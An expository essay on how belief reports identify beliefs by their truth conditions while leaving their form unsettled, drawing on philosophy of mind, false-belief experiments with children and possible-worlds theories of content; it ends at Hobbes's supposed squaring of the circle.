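# Describing beliefs by how the world would be if they were true, and what this leaves hidden from introspection

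## What a belief report says and what it leaves out

A belief report is a sentence that states what someone thinks, such as "Ana thinks the shop is shut". People use belief reports to explain what others have done and to predict what they will do next. If Ana turns round at the corner with an empty bag, the report explains why. If she is still at home and out of milk, it supports the guess that she will try somewhere else. Philosophers use the term "folk psychology" for this everyday practice of explaining and predicting people's behaviour by what they believe, want and intend. Churchland (1981) argues in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes* that it rests on a shared and mostly tacit grasp of rough laws connecting a person's circumstances, inner states and behaviour.

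The report about Ana has two parts. "Ana thinks" names a person and a kind of state. "The shop is shut" is a complete sentence about a shop. It contains nothing about Ana, her memory or her brain, and anybody could check it by trying the door. In *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, the philosopher Stephen Stich calls the whole a belief sentence and the embedded part its content sentence. Oddly, he notes, the truth of the content sentence does not decide the truth of the whole, as it would after "it is not the case that". The shop may be shut without Ana having noticed, or open while she is sure it is shut. But the content sentence does fix the condition under which Ana is right, since her belief is true if and only if the shop is shut. The report therefore identifies Ana's state by describing how the shop would be if she were right.

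In philosophy, the truth condition of a belief or sentence is what must be the case for it to be true. The content of a mental or internal state is what it represents, and the content of a belief is how things are if the belief is true. Believing, wanting, hoping, fearing and doubting are all propositional attitudes, states in which a person takes some attitude to something's being so. The proposition is what the person believes, wants or doubts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* illustrates the terms with Galileo, whose belief that the earth moves is true if and only if the earth moves. The truth condition is the same whether he expresses the belief in Italian or English. Desires have a matching condition of satisfaction. For example, Ana's wish that the shop were open is satisfied if the shop is open. A content report identifies a state by describing how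 the world would be if the state were true.

In *A Content Theory of Belief*, Stich argues that speakers use themselves as the standard of comparison when they report beliefs. In saying that Ana believes the shop is shut, the speaker produces the words "the shop is shut" without asserting them. He would use those words to express a certain belief of his own, if he had it, and the report attributes to Ana a belief with the same content. This account needs two repairs. Defining the speaker's belief as the one behind a sincere assertion of the sentence would be circular, since a sincere assertion seems to be one that the belief itself causes, so Stich appeals instead to the typical pattern of causes behind straightforward assertion. And since there are beliefs that probably nobody has ever sincerely asserted, such as that Buckingham Palace is full of pickles, he identifies the relevant belief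 as the one that would play the central part in that pattern if the speaker were now to say the sentence in the ordinary way.

The speaker can follow this procedure without knowing how Ana's brain or his own stores information about the shop, because he matches their two states only by content.

### Three questions about a thought

We can ask at least three questions about Ana's thought: what she thinks, in what form she holds it, and how she came to it. On its face, the sentence "Ana thinks the shop is shut" answers only the first.

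The form of a thought, which philosophers also call its "vehicle" or "format", is the way the thinker represents its content. Ana's belief that the shop is shut could take the form of something like a sentence in her brain, or something like a map of the neighbourhood with the shop marked as closed. It could also be an image of a lowered shutter, or a pattern of activity across many nerve cells that resembles none of these.

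Process means the steps that produced a thought, a choice or an answer. Ana may think the shop is shut because she saw a dark window, because a neighbour told her, or because she worked it out from the day of the week. Belief reports can convey a little of this. "She thinks the shop is shut because she thinks it is Sunday" cites one belief as the cause of another, but it identifies the cause by its content and leaves out the steps between them. Churchland lists several abilities that folk psychology hardly explains: how memory finds the relevant item so fast, how a person catches a ball on the run, how the brain builds a three-dimensional scene from two flat retinal images, and how infants learn before they have language. He concludes that folk psychology is a radically false theory and that a finished neuroscience will displace it, beliefs and desires included. These failures do not establish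 that on their own, as Churchland concedes, because a theory can be true of what it covers and still cover little. But they do show that a person can report beliefs correctly and still leave much of how the mind works unexplained.

Folk psychology makes some assumptions about the form of beliefs. Stich observes that people ordinarily take beliefs to be complex states with parts that recur. The concept of water, for example, seems to figure both in the belief that Lake Michigan holds water and in the desire for a glass of it. People also expect beliefs to interact in ways that follow their logical structure. Someone who believes that all Italians love pasta, and then learns that everyone at Sven's party is Italian, will probably conclude that everyone at the party loves pasta. Some philosophers infer from such patterns that beliefs are sentences in the brain, perhaps in a special language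 of thought. Stich stresses that this is a further hypothesis, which its defenders offer as the best explanation of the patterns. A person can reject it and still use the word "believes" correctly.

He also uses a fantasy to describe what it would take to confirm such a hypothesis. Suppose surgeons found a tiny screen in someone's head, covered in English sentences. That alone would prove little, since nobody would take the sentences for the owner's beliefs if they were only the text of Gibbon's *Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire*. They would have to match what the owner believes, and change when the beliefs change. Even then they might be an idle by-product, as they would be if the surgeons could remove the screen without changing the person's behaviour or stream of consciousness. The telling experiment would be to cover up one line, "Sven is an Italian", and see whether the owner stops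 arriving at "Sven loves pasta". All these tests require more than belief reports, because they need access to the inside of the head, and the last also needs a way to interfere with it.

### The comparison with measurement

A thermometer in a pan of water reads 20 on the Celsius scale and 68 on the Fahrenheit scale. Both readings correctly identify the same state of the water, though neither number is part of that state. Numbers can label temperatures because temperatures are ordered and the numbers reproduce that order, so someone who knows how 20 and 30 are related knows something about how two pans of water with those readings are related.

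In the late 1970s and early 1980s, several philosophers began to argue that belief reports work in a similar way. Matthews (2011), in *Measurement-Theoretic Accounts of Propositional Attitudes*, names Churchland, Field, Stalnaker, Dennett and Davidson as the notable early proponents. On this view, "believes that it's sunny outside" is a measure predicate, similar to the phrases that assign a mass, a length or a temperature.

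Churchland's version sets "has a temperature of *n*" beside "believes that *p*". Each phrase has a gap. A number in the gap of the one yields a definite physical property, and a proposition in the gap of the other yields a definite state of mind. In both cases, too, one can state general laws that exploit relations among the things that fill the gaps. Two of his examples, put into words, run as follows:

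- For every body *x*, mass *m* and force *f*: if *x* has mass *m* and a net force *f* acts on it, then *x* accelerates at *f*/*m*.
- For every person *x* and all propositions *p* and *q*: if *x* believes that *p*, and believes that if *p* then *q*, then, barring confusion, distraction and the like, *x* believes that *q*.

The law about bodies relies on division, a relation among numbers, while the law about people relies on logical consequence, a relation among propositions. If Ana believes that it is Sunday, and that if it is Sunday the shop is shut, we can use the law to predict that she will believe the shop is shut. We can do this without knowing how she represents Sundays, much as we can calculate a body's acceleration without knowing whether it is lead or cork.

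Like a temperature reading, a belief report is a label outside the thing it labels, belongs to a system whose internal relations match relations among the things labelled, and is useful for prediction. But some features of a label belong only to the labelling system. Water at 20°C is also at 68°F, and although 20 is divisible by five and 68 is not, no fact about the water corresponds to that difference. Similarly, "The shop is shut" has a subject and a predicate, but it does not follow that Ana's belief has two matching parts. Glauer (2015) argues in *The semantic reading of propositionality and its relation to cognitive-representational explanations* that nothing about the structure of a thinker's cognition follows from the structure of belief reports alone. If Ana's belief does have parts, the reason to think so comes from elsewhere, such as the recurring concepts that Stich describes.

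Philosophers disagree about how much further the comparison goes. A tradition going back to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell holds that to believe something is to stand in a relation to a proposition. The grammar of "Ana believes that *p*" suggests such a relation. But the grammar of "the water has a temperature of 20" suggests a relation to a number, and hardly anyone thinks that the water is warm because of a relation to the number 20. Proponents of the measurement view, as Davies (1999) puts it in *Davidson, indeterminacy, and measurement*, hold that having an attitude is no more a causally significant relation to a proposition than weighing 10 grams is one to the number 10. Matthews (1994), in *The measure of mind*, therefore treats the comparison as a threat to the relational tradition.

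Crane (1992), in *Numbers and Propositions*, objects that the comparison with measurement fails in a critical respect. The same weight is assigned different numbers in pounds and kilograms, and the choice of unit is arbitrary. Choosing a language in which to identify a belief is something like choosing a unit, since Fred's belief that snow is white is the same belief whether one identifies it by an Italian sentence or a German one. But Crane argues that there is no such freedom in choosing a proposition, because a different proposition identifies a different belief. Joseph Melia replied that there is some freedom even here. A theorist may take the object of the belief that *a* stands in relation *R* to *b* to be either of two distinct mathematical objects, the ordered triple ⟨*a*, *R*, *b*⟩ or the triple ⟨*R*, *a*, *b*⟩. Crane grants the example but denies that it matters, because both triples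 play the same role in the theory. They represent the world as being the same way and are true under the same condition. He says that this role cannot vary while the belief stays the same.

Crane seems to be right about this, so the thermometer readings 20 and 68 correspond to two sentences for one content, not to two contents. His point is compatible with the claim that a report leaves the form open, because he ties a belief to the way it represents the world, and a sentence, a map and an image can each represent a shop as shut.

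Another dispute is about whether beliefs involve inner sentences. In a later book, *The Measure of Mind*, Matthews argues against the view that having a propositional attitude consists in having an explicit inner representation with a certain causal role, and he offers the measurement account as the alternative. Others have argued that comparing belief reports to measurements removes any need to suppose that there are sentences in a language of thought. *What Do Propositions Measure in Folk Psychology* (Weatherall, 1996) examines this argument. The comparison alone does not establish that conclusion. We cannot tell from a thermometer reading whether water consists of molecules, and it would be a mistake to conclude that there are none. Similarly, a belief report can be correct whether or not the believer has sentences in the head.

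### From content to form

The argument at the centre of the subject has four steps.

1. A content report identifies a state by giving its truth condition.
2. States that differ in form can share a truth condition.
3. So a content report does not settle the form of the state that it identifies.
4. If introspection yields only content reports, then introspection does not settle the form of a person's own states either.

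The argument's first step is close to a definition, though a belief's content may include more than its truth condition. Some pairs of beliefs seem to differ even though no possible state of the world would make one true and the other false, which is a problem for theories that equate a belief's content with the set of possible worlds where it is true. But even if contents are finer than truth conditions, the argument still holds as long as two states of different form can share a content. It would fail only if states of different form always had different contents, and then English and Italian speakers could hardly believe the same thing about the earth.

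A note on the kitchen table that reads "the shop is shut" and a sketch of the street with the shop crossed out illustrate the second step. Given the convention that a crossed-out shop is shut, both are correct if and only if the shop is shut, although a sketch will usually also show where the shop stands and what is next to it. Some thoughts are easier to express in one form than in another. It is hard to draw the thought that if the shop is shut then the bakery is open, and a person who has many thoughts like that probably has something more than pictures to think with. Content reports can therefore be evidence about form when combined with assumptions about what each form can express. The word "settle" in the third step allows for such evidence.

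The fourth step brings in introspection, which is roughly finding out about one's own current states in a way that others cannot use. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Introspection* (2010), no simple characterization is widely accepted, but there are three minimal conditions. The process must aim at knowledge of mental matters, of one's own mind only, and of the present or the moment just past. Someone who learns that she is angry by seeing her face in a mirror has not introspected, because anybody else in the room could have learned it the same way. Philosophers disagree about what else is required, including whether introspection has to detect a state that was already there.

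The argument depends on the assumption that introspection reveals only the content of a belief, and there are reasons to accept it. When somebody asks Ana what she thinks about the shop, she answers "that it's shut", which is a report of content, and she may well reach that answer by thinking about the shop rather than herself. Churchland's view of introspection also supports the assumption. He takes an introspective judgment to be a learned habit of responding to one's inner states with the concepts one has, and people's concepts for their beliefs come from folk psychology, which sorts beliefs by proposition. But his view implies that the limit might not be permanent. He expects that people who had learned the concepts of a finished neuroscience could introspect in those terms, and they might report much more than content.

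Ordinary speech gives some reasons to disagree. People say that they saw something in the mind's eye, or that they said it to themselves in words, and these sound like reports of form. If these reports are reliable, introspection yields more than reports of content, and the fourth step does not apply. In *You Don't Know How you Think*, Machery (2004) argues against one inference of this kind, that people think in a language because they notice inner speech. He argues that it confuses the content of thoughts with their vehicles. If Ana hears the words "it's shut" in her head, she has a state that represents those words, but this does not establish what carries that state.

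The answer may differ for process and form. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson denied that people have access to the processes behind their attitudes and behaviour, but allowed that people can be nearly certain of the attitudes themselves. Someone could accept that and still hold that people know whether they think in pictures. The "if" can be tested by comparing what people or machines report about their own states with what other methods show about those states. The fourth step concerns only introspection, so experiments and brain recordings could still reveal form even if introspection cannot.

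Some of the evidence comes from language models. A language model is a computer program that takes in a text and computes which word or piece of a word is likely to come next. It produces whole answers by adding one piece at a time. Current language models are neural networks, which compute in successive stages called layers. At each layer, the network computes a long list of numbers, called an activation, for every position in the text. Researchers with access to the network can copy an activation while the program runs. They can also overwrite it and observe how the answer changes, which is roughly what Stich's surgeons would do by covering a line on the screen.

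## How children and adults attribute false beliefs: the moved chocolate

Anyone who knows the facts can often predict what a person with a true belief will do without thinking about the belief. When the belief is false, the facts and the belief lead to different predictions, so psychologists have used false beliefs to test whether children understand belief. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced the best-known test in 1983. *Extended difficulties with counterfactuals persist in reasoning with false beliefs* (Rafetseder, O'Brien and colleagues, 2021) describes a version in which a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a drawer and goes away. While he is away, his mother uses some of the chocolate to bake a cake and puts the rest in the cupboard. Maxi comes back, and the experimenter asks the child, who saw the chocolate being moved, where Maxi will look for it.

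Wimmer and Perner told two such stories to children between three and nine. According to their abstract, reproduced in PsychTable's *Theory of Mind*, none of the three- to four-year-olds pointed to the original place in both stories, but 57% of the four- to six-year-olds and 86% of the six- to nine-year-olds did. Forgetting explains few of the four- to six-year-olds' mistakes, because they failed to remember the original location in only about 20% of the cases where they answered wrongly.

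In the next part of the story, Maxi wanted either to mislead a rival about the chocolate or to tell a friend the truth. Children who had correctly said that Maxi would look in the drawer also said, 85% of the time, that he would send the rival to the cupboard and the friend to the drawer. Maxi's lie would therefore send the rival to where the chocolate actually was. A child who had only learned that people return to where they left things would have no reason to predict that lie. The children seem to have treated the drawer as the chocolate's location for all of Maxi's purposes, including lying.

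To answer correctly, the child describes the kitchen as it would be if Maxi were right. The child knows that the sentence "The chocolate is in the drawer" is false of the real kitchen, but it is the right content sentence for Maxi's belief.

The conditional "If Maxi were right, the chocolate would be in the drawer" only restates what Maxi believes, so nobody could use it to find out what he believes. It is easy to confuse with "If his mother had not moved the chocolate, it would be in the drawer," which is about the chocolate alone. A child can work out this second conditional from the story, and it gives the place where Maxi thinks the chocolate is because the move is exactly what he missed. The review *Imaginative Thought* describes the same inference for a simpler version of the task, in which Ann moves Sally's ball from a basket to a box.

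Psychologists disagree about what passing or failing the task shows. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children all over the world go from consistently wrong answers to consistently right ones, typically in the preschool years. But Bloom and German (2000) point out that even the simple version demands more than an understanding of belief, since the child must follow two characters, realise that Sally could not have seen the switch, and remember both locations. A child may also pass without understanding false belief. With only two boxes, the child can reason that Maxi does not know where the chocolate is and so will choose the wrong box. Medical Xpress (2021) reports work with three boxes, where this reasoning leaves two possible answers, and children did not answer reliably until six or seven. Other evidence suggests that understanding begins earlier, because infants'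 looking behaviour seems sensitive to what others believe, although Rafetseder and colleagues note that several attempts to replicate those findings have run into serious difficulties.

### The link with counterfactual reasoning

A counterfactual question asks how things would be if something had gone differently. If children work out Maxi's belief by answering such a question, then children who cannot answer it should also fail the belief task. Riggs, Peterson and colleagues (1998) tested this in *Are errors in false belief tasks symptomatic of a broader difficulty*. In three experiments, they asked three- and four-year-olds false-belief questions and counterfactual questions about physical states, which required no understanding of belief. Guajardo and Turley-Ames (2004) quote two of the physical-state questions in *Preschoolers' generation of different types of counterfactual statements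 and theory of mind*. One was "If Mummy had not baked a cake, where would the chocolate be?" The other asked where Peter would be if there had not been a fire (in bed).

Young children often make what Riggs and colleagues call realist errors, answering with how things actually are. Children who made these errors on false-belief questions tended to make them on counterfactual questions too, even after the researchers allowed for age and verbal ability. Rafetseder and colleagues report that the analysis accounted for 80% of the variation in false-belief scores in the second experiment (R² = .80) and 47% in the third (R² = .47), though both samples appear to have been small. In a fourth experiment, children made significantly fewer realist errors when they had to infer a future hypothetical state. So the children could suppose things, but they had more trouble when the supposition conflicted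 with what they knew had happened.

Donald Peterson and Kevin Riggs later proposed a single procedure for both questions. The child takes everything she knows about the story, sets aside one fact, and answers from what remains. The counterfactual question states which fact to set aside, but for the belief question the child must first work out what Maxi missed, and then attribute the answer to him. In *Belief ascription and the Ramsey test* (2013), Krzyżanowska connects this procedure with the philosopher Frank Ramsey's suggestion that people assess an "if" sentence by temporarily adding the "if" part to their beliefs and seeing whether the rest follows.

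However, children can answer easy counterfactual questions well before they can attribute false beliefs. Perner, Sprung and Steinkogler (2004), in *Counterfactual conditionals and false belief*, told children travel stories. When each starting point led to exactly one destination, three-and-a-half-year-olds answered 75% of the counterfactual questions correctly. Children reached that level about a year later when every starting point was connected to every destination, and a year and a half later on false-belief questions. This rules out the simplest version of the proposal, on which the two kinds of question are equally hard, but belief questions may still require counterfactual reasoning plus something else.

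A more serious challenge is that children may only appear to reason counterfactually. When adults consider what would have happened otherwise, they change what the "if" clause says and whatever depends on it, and keep everything else the same. Philosophers call this reasoning about the nearest possible world. Leahy, Rafetseder and Perner (2014), in *Basic Conditional Reasoning*, argue that children use a simpler method that can look like the adult one. The children ignore every feature of the story that isn't permanent and reason as if about a new case.

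Rafetseder and Perner (2018), in *Belief and Counterfactuality*, describe an experiment that separates the two methods. Two puppets, Carol and Max, walk over a clean floor in muddy shoes, and participants are asked whether the floor would be dirty or clean if Carol had taken hers off. Adults and older children correctly say it would still be dirty, because of Max, but over 80% of five- and six-year-olds said it would be clean. But when Rafetseder and Perner had the puppets leave footprints in different colours and changed the order of events, errors of this kind fell to around 19% at the same age.

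Both methods give the same answer about the moved chocolate. Chocolate that someone puts in a drawer will normally be there later, so a child who ignores the rest of the story still says "the drawer". Children who answer correctly about Maxi may therefore be using the simpler method. To test whether the same weakness affects how people attribute beliefs, Rafetseder and colleagues needed a story in which the two methods gave different answers.

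In the story, a mother puts sweets on a high shelf, which her tall son can reach and her small daughter cannot. The boy ducks as he comes into the kitchen, and the mother, who sees him only from the corner of her eye, mistakes him for his sister. He carries the sweets to his room. The question is where the mother thinks the sweets are. She thinks her daughter came in, and her daughter could not have reached them, so she should think they are still on the shelf. A child hearing the story who forgets that the girl can't reach the shelf will say "the girl's room", because that is where the girl takes sweets when she finds them.

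The researchers tested sixty children aged 7 to 14 and twenty adults. The table gives the mean number of correct answers out of two when the sweets were on the high shelf and, for comparison, when they were at the bottom of the cupboard, where both children could reach them and the simpler method works.

| Age group | High shelf: what mother thinks | High shelf: counterfactual | Low position: what mother thinks | Low position: counterfactual |
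|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7–8 years | 0.40 | 0.85 | 1.85 | 1.80 |
| 9–11 years | 0.95 | 1.35 | 1.95 | 1.85 |
| 12–14 years | 1.40 | 1.35 | 1.90 | 1.75 |
| Adults | 1.70 | 1.80 | 1.95 | 1.90 |

Every participant correctly said whom the mother believed she had seen. The seven- and eight-year-olds could therefore attribute a false belief to her, but most could not work out what else she would believe as a result. Their errors on the two kinds of question were also correlated, at .56, and the correlation was .73 in a simpler second experiment with 85 children aged 3 to 12. Poor memory for the story is an unlikely explanation, because only three children made any mistake on the control questions.

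This is better evidence for the link than the early correlations, because making the counterfactual harder made the belief question harder too. It also counts against Peterson and Riggs's procedure as they stated it. Setting aside one fact is no harder when the sweets are on the high shelf than when they are at the bottom, so the procedure does not explain the gap between the two conditions. But the results do not prove that children answer the belief question by first answering the counterfactual one. Both may depend on an ability to hold the rest of a story fixed while changing part of it.

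### Theory, simulation and reasons

Three main accounts explain how an attributor gets from the story to "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the drawer". In the first, "theory theory", the attributor applies a theory of how minds work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as a Theory* (1997) describes this as the mainstream view in analytic philosophy, and Churchland's comparison of belief laws with physical laws belongs to it. Some supporters hold that the theory is part of an inherited mental module, and others that children construct it from evidence, much as scientists do.

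The theory needs only a few principles to explain what Maxi does. People believe what they have seen, and keep believing it until they learn otherwise. Maxi saw the chocolate put in the drawer and did not see it moved, so he believes it is still there. People also do what they believe will get them what they want, so Maxi, who wants the chocolate, goes to the drawer. This explanation is clear and general, and it accounts for the three-year-old's mistake by supposing that her theory does not yet include false belief.

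However, it does not require the person attributing the belief to consider where the chocolate would be if the mother had not moved it. Supporters such as Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman reply that any causal theory allows its user to draw counterfactual conclusions. Rafetseder and colleagues answer that those conclusions differ in kind from the ones tested in the experiments. Someone with a theory of mind may be able to work out where Maxi would go if he had seen the move, whereas participants in the experiments were asked where some sweets would be if a different child had come for them.

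In *Folk Psychology as Simulation* (1986), the philosopher Robert Gordon rejected the idea that we use a theory to attribute beliefs. In his view, we imagine ourselves in the other person's situation and respond to it with our ordinary abilities. To say that Maxi believes the chocolate is in the drawer is to say "the chocolate is in the drawer" while playing Maxi's part. Gordon treats reports of one's own beliefs differently, as answers to questions about the world. W. V. Quine had made a similar suggestion in *Word and Object* (1960), writing that when we report someone's attitude, we project ourselves into the state of mind we imagine they have, then say in our own language what comes naturally to us there. He called this a dramatic act and noted that people do it even for a mouse.

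This fits Stich's view that a speaker who reports a belief says the content sentence without asserting it, as an actor says a line. It also explains why attributing a belief requires so little knowledge of psychology. A child who imagines having left chocolate in a drawer, and having seen nothing since, will head for the drawer. A three-year-old who goes to the cupboard has let her own knowledge that the chocolate was moved affect what she imagines.

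Rafetseder and colleagues object that simulation does not predict the errors about the sweets. The mother thinks the girl came, so she uses no counterfactual reasoning, and a child who simulates her should not need any either. This objection seems weaker than the one against theory theory. The child knows that the boy came, so to play the mother she must suppose that the girl came and decide which other facts to keep in the pretence. If she leaves out the high shelf, she will say the sweets are in the girl's room, as she does when the experimenter asks the counterfactual question directly. Simulation theory does not predict when she will leave it out, but it is at least compatible with the result.

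Perner and the philosopher Johannes Roessler proposed the third account, which they call "teleology", in 2010. On this view, people first make sense of each other by looking for facts that give a good reason to act. If Sarah wants to please her mother, who likes a clean floor, dirt on the floor gives Sarah a reason to clean it, and we can predict that she will without mentioning what she believes. *The practical other* applies this to Maxi. The chocolate is in the cupboard, so Maxi has good reason to go there, and the three-year-old answers that he will. On this account, her mistake comes from a method that works well whenever everybody knows the same facts.

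Older children keep the method and apply it within the other person's perspective. They set aside the events Maxi had no chance to notice and ask what there would be reason to think and do if only the remaining events had happened. If nobody had moved the chocolate, it would be in the drawer, and Maxi would have good reason to go there. The counterfactual is a step in attributing the belief, which explains why the two kinds of question get the same wrong answers and why stories with a misleading shortcut are harder.

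All three accounts give the right prediction about Maxi, so the original experiment can't be used to choose between them. The later experiments fit teleology best, but Perner, who proposed it, worked on them. A simulation theorist could also probably explain most of the findings. People probably don't always use the same method either. For example, an adult who knows that Maxi is forgetful may well rely on a generalisation about him.

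### How adults explain actions

Adults cite facts as reasons too. Asked why a man took his umbrella, people may say "because it was raining" or "because he thought it was raining". The psychologist Bertram Malle classes both as belief reasons, since the rain could be the man's reason only if he was aware of it. He calls the first unmarked and the second marked, because only the second contains a verb such as "thought". The unmarked version has the same form as a teleologist's explanation, since it cites a fact about the weather rather than a fact about the man's mind.

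The choice between them depends largely on whether the speaker accepts the belief. "Because it was raining" commits the speaker to the claim that it was raining. Someone who knows the sky was clear has to add "he thought", and someone who is unsure, or who wants to distance themselves from the man's judgment, tends to add it too. Malle and his colleagues also found that people leave out the marker more often when explaining their own actions than when explaining someone else's, as one would expect, since people don't usually doubt their own current beliefs.

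People explaining Maxi's action almost have to use the marker, since nobody who knows the story can say that he went to the drawer because the chocolate was there. But adults can still explain a similar action without mentioning a mental state. Rafetseder and Perner showed participants a story in which Lisa looks for her teddy in a basket after it has been moved, and asked why she looked there. Participants got one point for correctly predicting where Lisa would look. Their explanation got two points if it named a mental state, such as "she thinks it is still there", and one if it gave a relevant fact, such as that she had put it there first. The small group of adults all predicted correctly and averaged about 2.3 points out of 3, so at least about a third of them did not name a mental state, even though the belief was false and the question was about an action that depended on it.

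People use reasons of either sort selectively. Curry (2018), in *Beliefs as inner causes*, reviews Malle's findings that people reliably sort behaviour into intentional and unintentional, and that the more intentional an action seems to them, the more likely they are to explain it by reasons. People also judge an action to be more intentional when they have heard it explained by a reason. For example, a boy may cry out because he feels a pain or because he believes that crying will bring his mother, and only the second explanation makes the cry intentional.

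### Whether people take beliefs to be inner causes

"Maxi went to the drawer because he thought the chocolate was there" sounds like a causal explanation, and many philosophers have taken it to be one. They usually credit this view to Donald Davidson, who argued in 1963 that a reason explains an action only if it is also a cause. Jerry Fodor and Churchland both assumed that ordinary people regard beliefs as inner causes. Fodor used this assumption to argue that beliefs exist, and Churchland used it to argue that they do not.

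Curry denies that there is good evidence for this assumption. He distinguishes two kinds of causation. An event depends on another if it would not have happened without the other, and it produces another if it helps bring the other about, as one part of a machine moves the next. Everyone in the dispute can accept that Maxi would not have gone to the drawer if he had not thought the chocolate was there. They disagree about whether people also picture the belief as a working part inside Maxi that sets him walking. Curry instead defends Gilbert Ryle's view that a belief is a pattern of living. Maxi believes that the chocolate is in the drawer if he is disposed to look there, send a friend there, be surprised when the drawer is empty, and so on.

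Curry knows of no experiment on belief attribution that tested whether people think of beliefs as producing actions. The link between belief attribution and counterfactual reasoning does not settle the question, because it fits at least as well with people thinking that actions depend on beliefs in some other way. He finds more relevant evidence in research on explanation. Preschoolers give physical explanations almost exclusively for movements with physical causes, while nearly all their explanations of intended actions refer to states such as beliefs and desires. Conversations with parents about how actions depend on beliefs affect how soon children pass false-belief tasks, but conversations about physical causes do not make children pass sooner. Adults who explain an action by a belief are often trying to show what justified the action, or why someone would deliberately do something so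 odd.

This evidence shows that people distinguish reasons from pushes and pains, but not that they think beliefs have no effects. A speaker may cite a belief to justify an action and still assume that the belief caused the action.

The evidence on the other side is not strong either. An older tradition in psychology, going back to Fritz Heider, divided explanations into those that cite the situation and those that cite something in the person, so it counted beliefs as inner causes from the start. The philosopher Daniel Hutto grants that many people, when they theorise about the mind, say that mental states cause behaviour mechanically, but he doubts that they get this idea from their own practice of explaining each other. Children understand from an early age that conscious thoughts and feelings are inner and unobservable, but Curry knows of no similar finding about beliefs. Stich's observation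 that people expect beliefs to combine according to their logical structure is perhaps more suggestive, since people naturally think of things that combine as separate states. But a follower of Ryle can say that this expectation is about how a person's dispositions fit together.

Davidson's argument raises a difficulty that dependence alone may not solve. Suppose Ana needs milk and also thinks a friend is working at the shop, and either reason would have been enough for her to walk there. She may have gone only for the milk. She would still have gone if she had not needed milk, so her going does not depend on that reason, even though it is why she went. It is natural to say that one reason moved her and the other did not. Curry replies that a belief can be the one reason that explains an action without producing it from within, because the belief reveals the pattern to which the action belongs.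 A defender of this reply would have to find the difference between Ana's two reasons elsewhere in her conduct, for example in what she does if the shop has no milk.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws a related contrast between "heavy-duty" and "light-duty" readings of folk psychology. On a heavy-duty reading, belief reports are about inner states that cause behaviour. Light-duty readings don't require such states. Daniel Dennett, for example, holds that attributing beliefs is a strategy for predicting what a system will do. If the heavy-duty reading is correct, "Maxi thinks the chocolate is in the drawer" refers to a state inside Maxi but doesn't specify its form. If Ryle and Curry are correct, the report could be true even if no single state in Maxi's head represented the chocolate as being in the drawer.

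## Beliefs that no possible world fits: Pierre's London and the squared circle

Maxi's belief that the chocolate is in the drawer is false, but we can easily describe how things would be if it were true. Several philosophers have turned such descriptions into an exact theory, which identifies the content of a belief with the set of possible worlds in which the belief is true. A possible world is a complete way things could have been, one that settles every question of fact. Jaakko Hintikka developed this approach in 1962, and Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis later defended versions of it. Soames (2023), in *Why the Traditional Conceptions of Propositions can't be Correct*, counts it as one of the two leading traditional views of what a proposition is.

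### Contents as sets of worlds

Suppose that only two facts matter, whether the shop is open and whether the bakery is open. Then there are four possible worlds.

| World | Shop | Bakery |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | shut | open |
| 2 | shut | shut |
| 3 | open | open |
| 4 | open | shut |

"The shop is shut" is true in worlds 1 and 2, so its content is the set {1, 2}. The longer sentence "Either the shop is shut and the bakery is open, or the shop is shut and so is the bakery" is also true in exactly those worlds. On this theory the two sentences have the same content, even though only the second mentions the bakery.

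Ana's beliefs as a whole also correspond to a set of worlds, *B*, which contains every world compatible with what she believes. She believes that *p* if *p* is true in every world in *B* (*B* ⊆ *p*). If *B* is {1, 2}, she believes that the shop is shut and has no opinion about the bakery. Suppose a neighbour then tells her that if the shop is shut, the bakery is open. That sentence is false only in world 2, so once she accepts it, only world 1 remains in *B* and she believes that the bakery is open. Churchland's law about people who believe that *p*, and that if *p* then *q*, follows from these definitions alone, even without his proviso about confusion and distraction. This is a first sign that the theory describes a better reasoner than any actual person.

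Stalnaker wants contents this coarse because he holds that to have certain beliefs and desires is, roughly, to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy the desires if the beliefs were true. Beliefs that are true in exactly the same worlds make the same actions successful, so this kind of behaviour gives no reason to distinguish them. In *Mental Content and Linguistic Form*, Stalnaker (1990) adds an account of how a state gets its content. A state carries the information that *p* if the fact that *p* caused it and the subject would not otherwise have been in it. Since beliefs can be wrong, he defines a state's content as the information it would carry under normal conditions, a definition that both a map and a sentence could meet.

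Lewis refined this account in 1979 to deal with beliefs about oneself. Ana could know everything about the world and still not know which of its inhabitants she is. Lewis therefore took contents to be sets of "centred" worlds, which are worlds with one individual marked. According to *Attitudes and Ascriptions in Stalnaker Models*, Stalnaker agrees that centred worlds are needed to describe states of belief, but he keeps ordinary sets of worlds as the contents. The difficulties below affect both versions.

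### Notional worlds

Dennett's *Beyond belief* (1982) uses a looser idea, the "notional world", which is the world as a subject takes it to be. A theorist describes it much as a novelist describes an invented place, by working out what surroundings would suit the subject as she is now, with her expectations and habits. The notional world of a child waiting up for Father Christmas contains Father Christmas.

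A notional world has gaps, as a novel does. Ana's notional world doesn't fix how many loaves the bakery has left, whereas every possible world does. This difference is minor, since a set of worlds can represent her lack of an opinion by including a world for each number. The more important difference is that a notional world depends only on the subject. If somebody carried Ana to a perfect replica of her town while she slept, her notional world would stay the same. But a set of worlds in which this particular shop is shut involves a real shop, and Ana has beliefs about that shop only because of her dealings with it.

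Fiction also raises the possibility of contradiction. In *Comments on Dennett's "Beyond Belief"* (1980), written about a draft of Dennett's paper, the computer scientist John McCarthy suggested that notional worlds are partial worlds, which may have no consistent extension to a complete one. He thought it may be worth describing somebody who is wondering whether 189 is prime by imagining a partial world in which it is. Since 189 is 7 times 27, nobody could complete that world without contradiction.

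### The squared circle

Thomas Hobbes believed he had squared the circle, which means constructing a square of exactly the same area as a given circle in a finite number of steps, using only compasses and an unmarked ruler. He published his supposed solution in 1655 and quarrelled about it with the mathematician John Wallis for much of the rest of his life. In 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved a result about π that implies no such construction exists. Hobbes's belief is therefore true in no possible world, so its content, on the theory, is the empty set.

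If McCarthy's wonderer decided that 189 was prime, his belief would have the same content as Hobbes's, even if he had never heard of the circle problem. If Hobbes believed something true in no world, then his *B* had to be a subset of the empty set, and so was empty. The empty set is a subset of every set, so by the definition of belief, Hobbes believed everything, including that the shop was shut and that it was open. The theory is therefore no use for predicting what Hobbes would do, which is its purpose.

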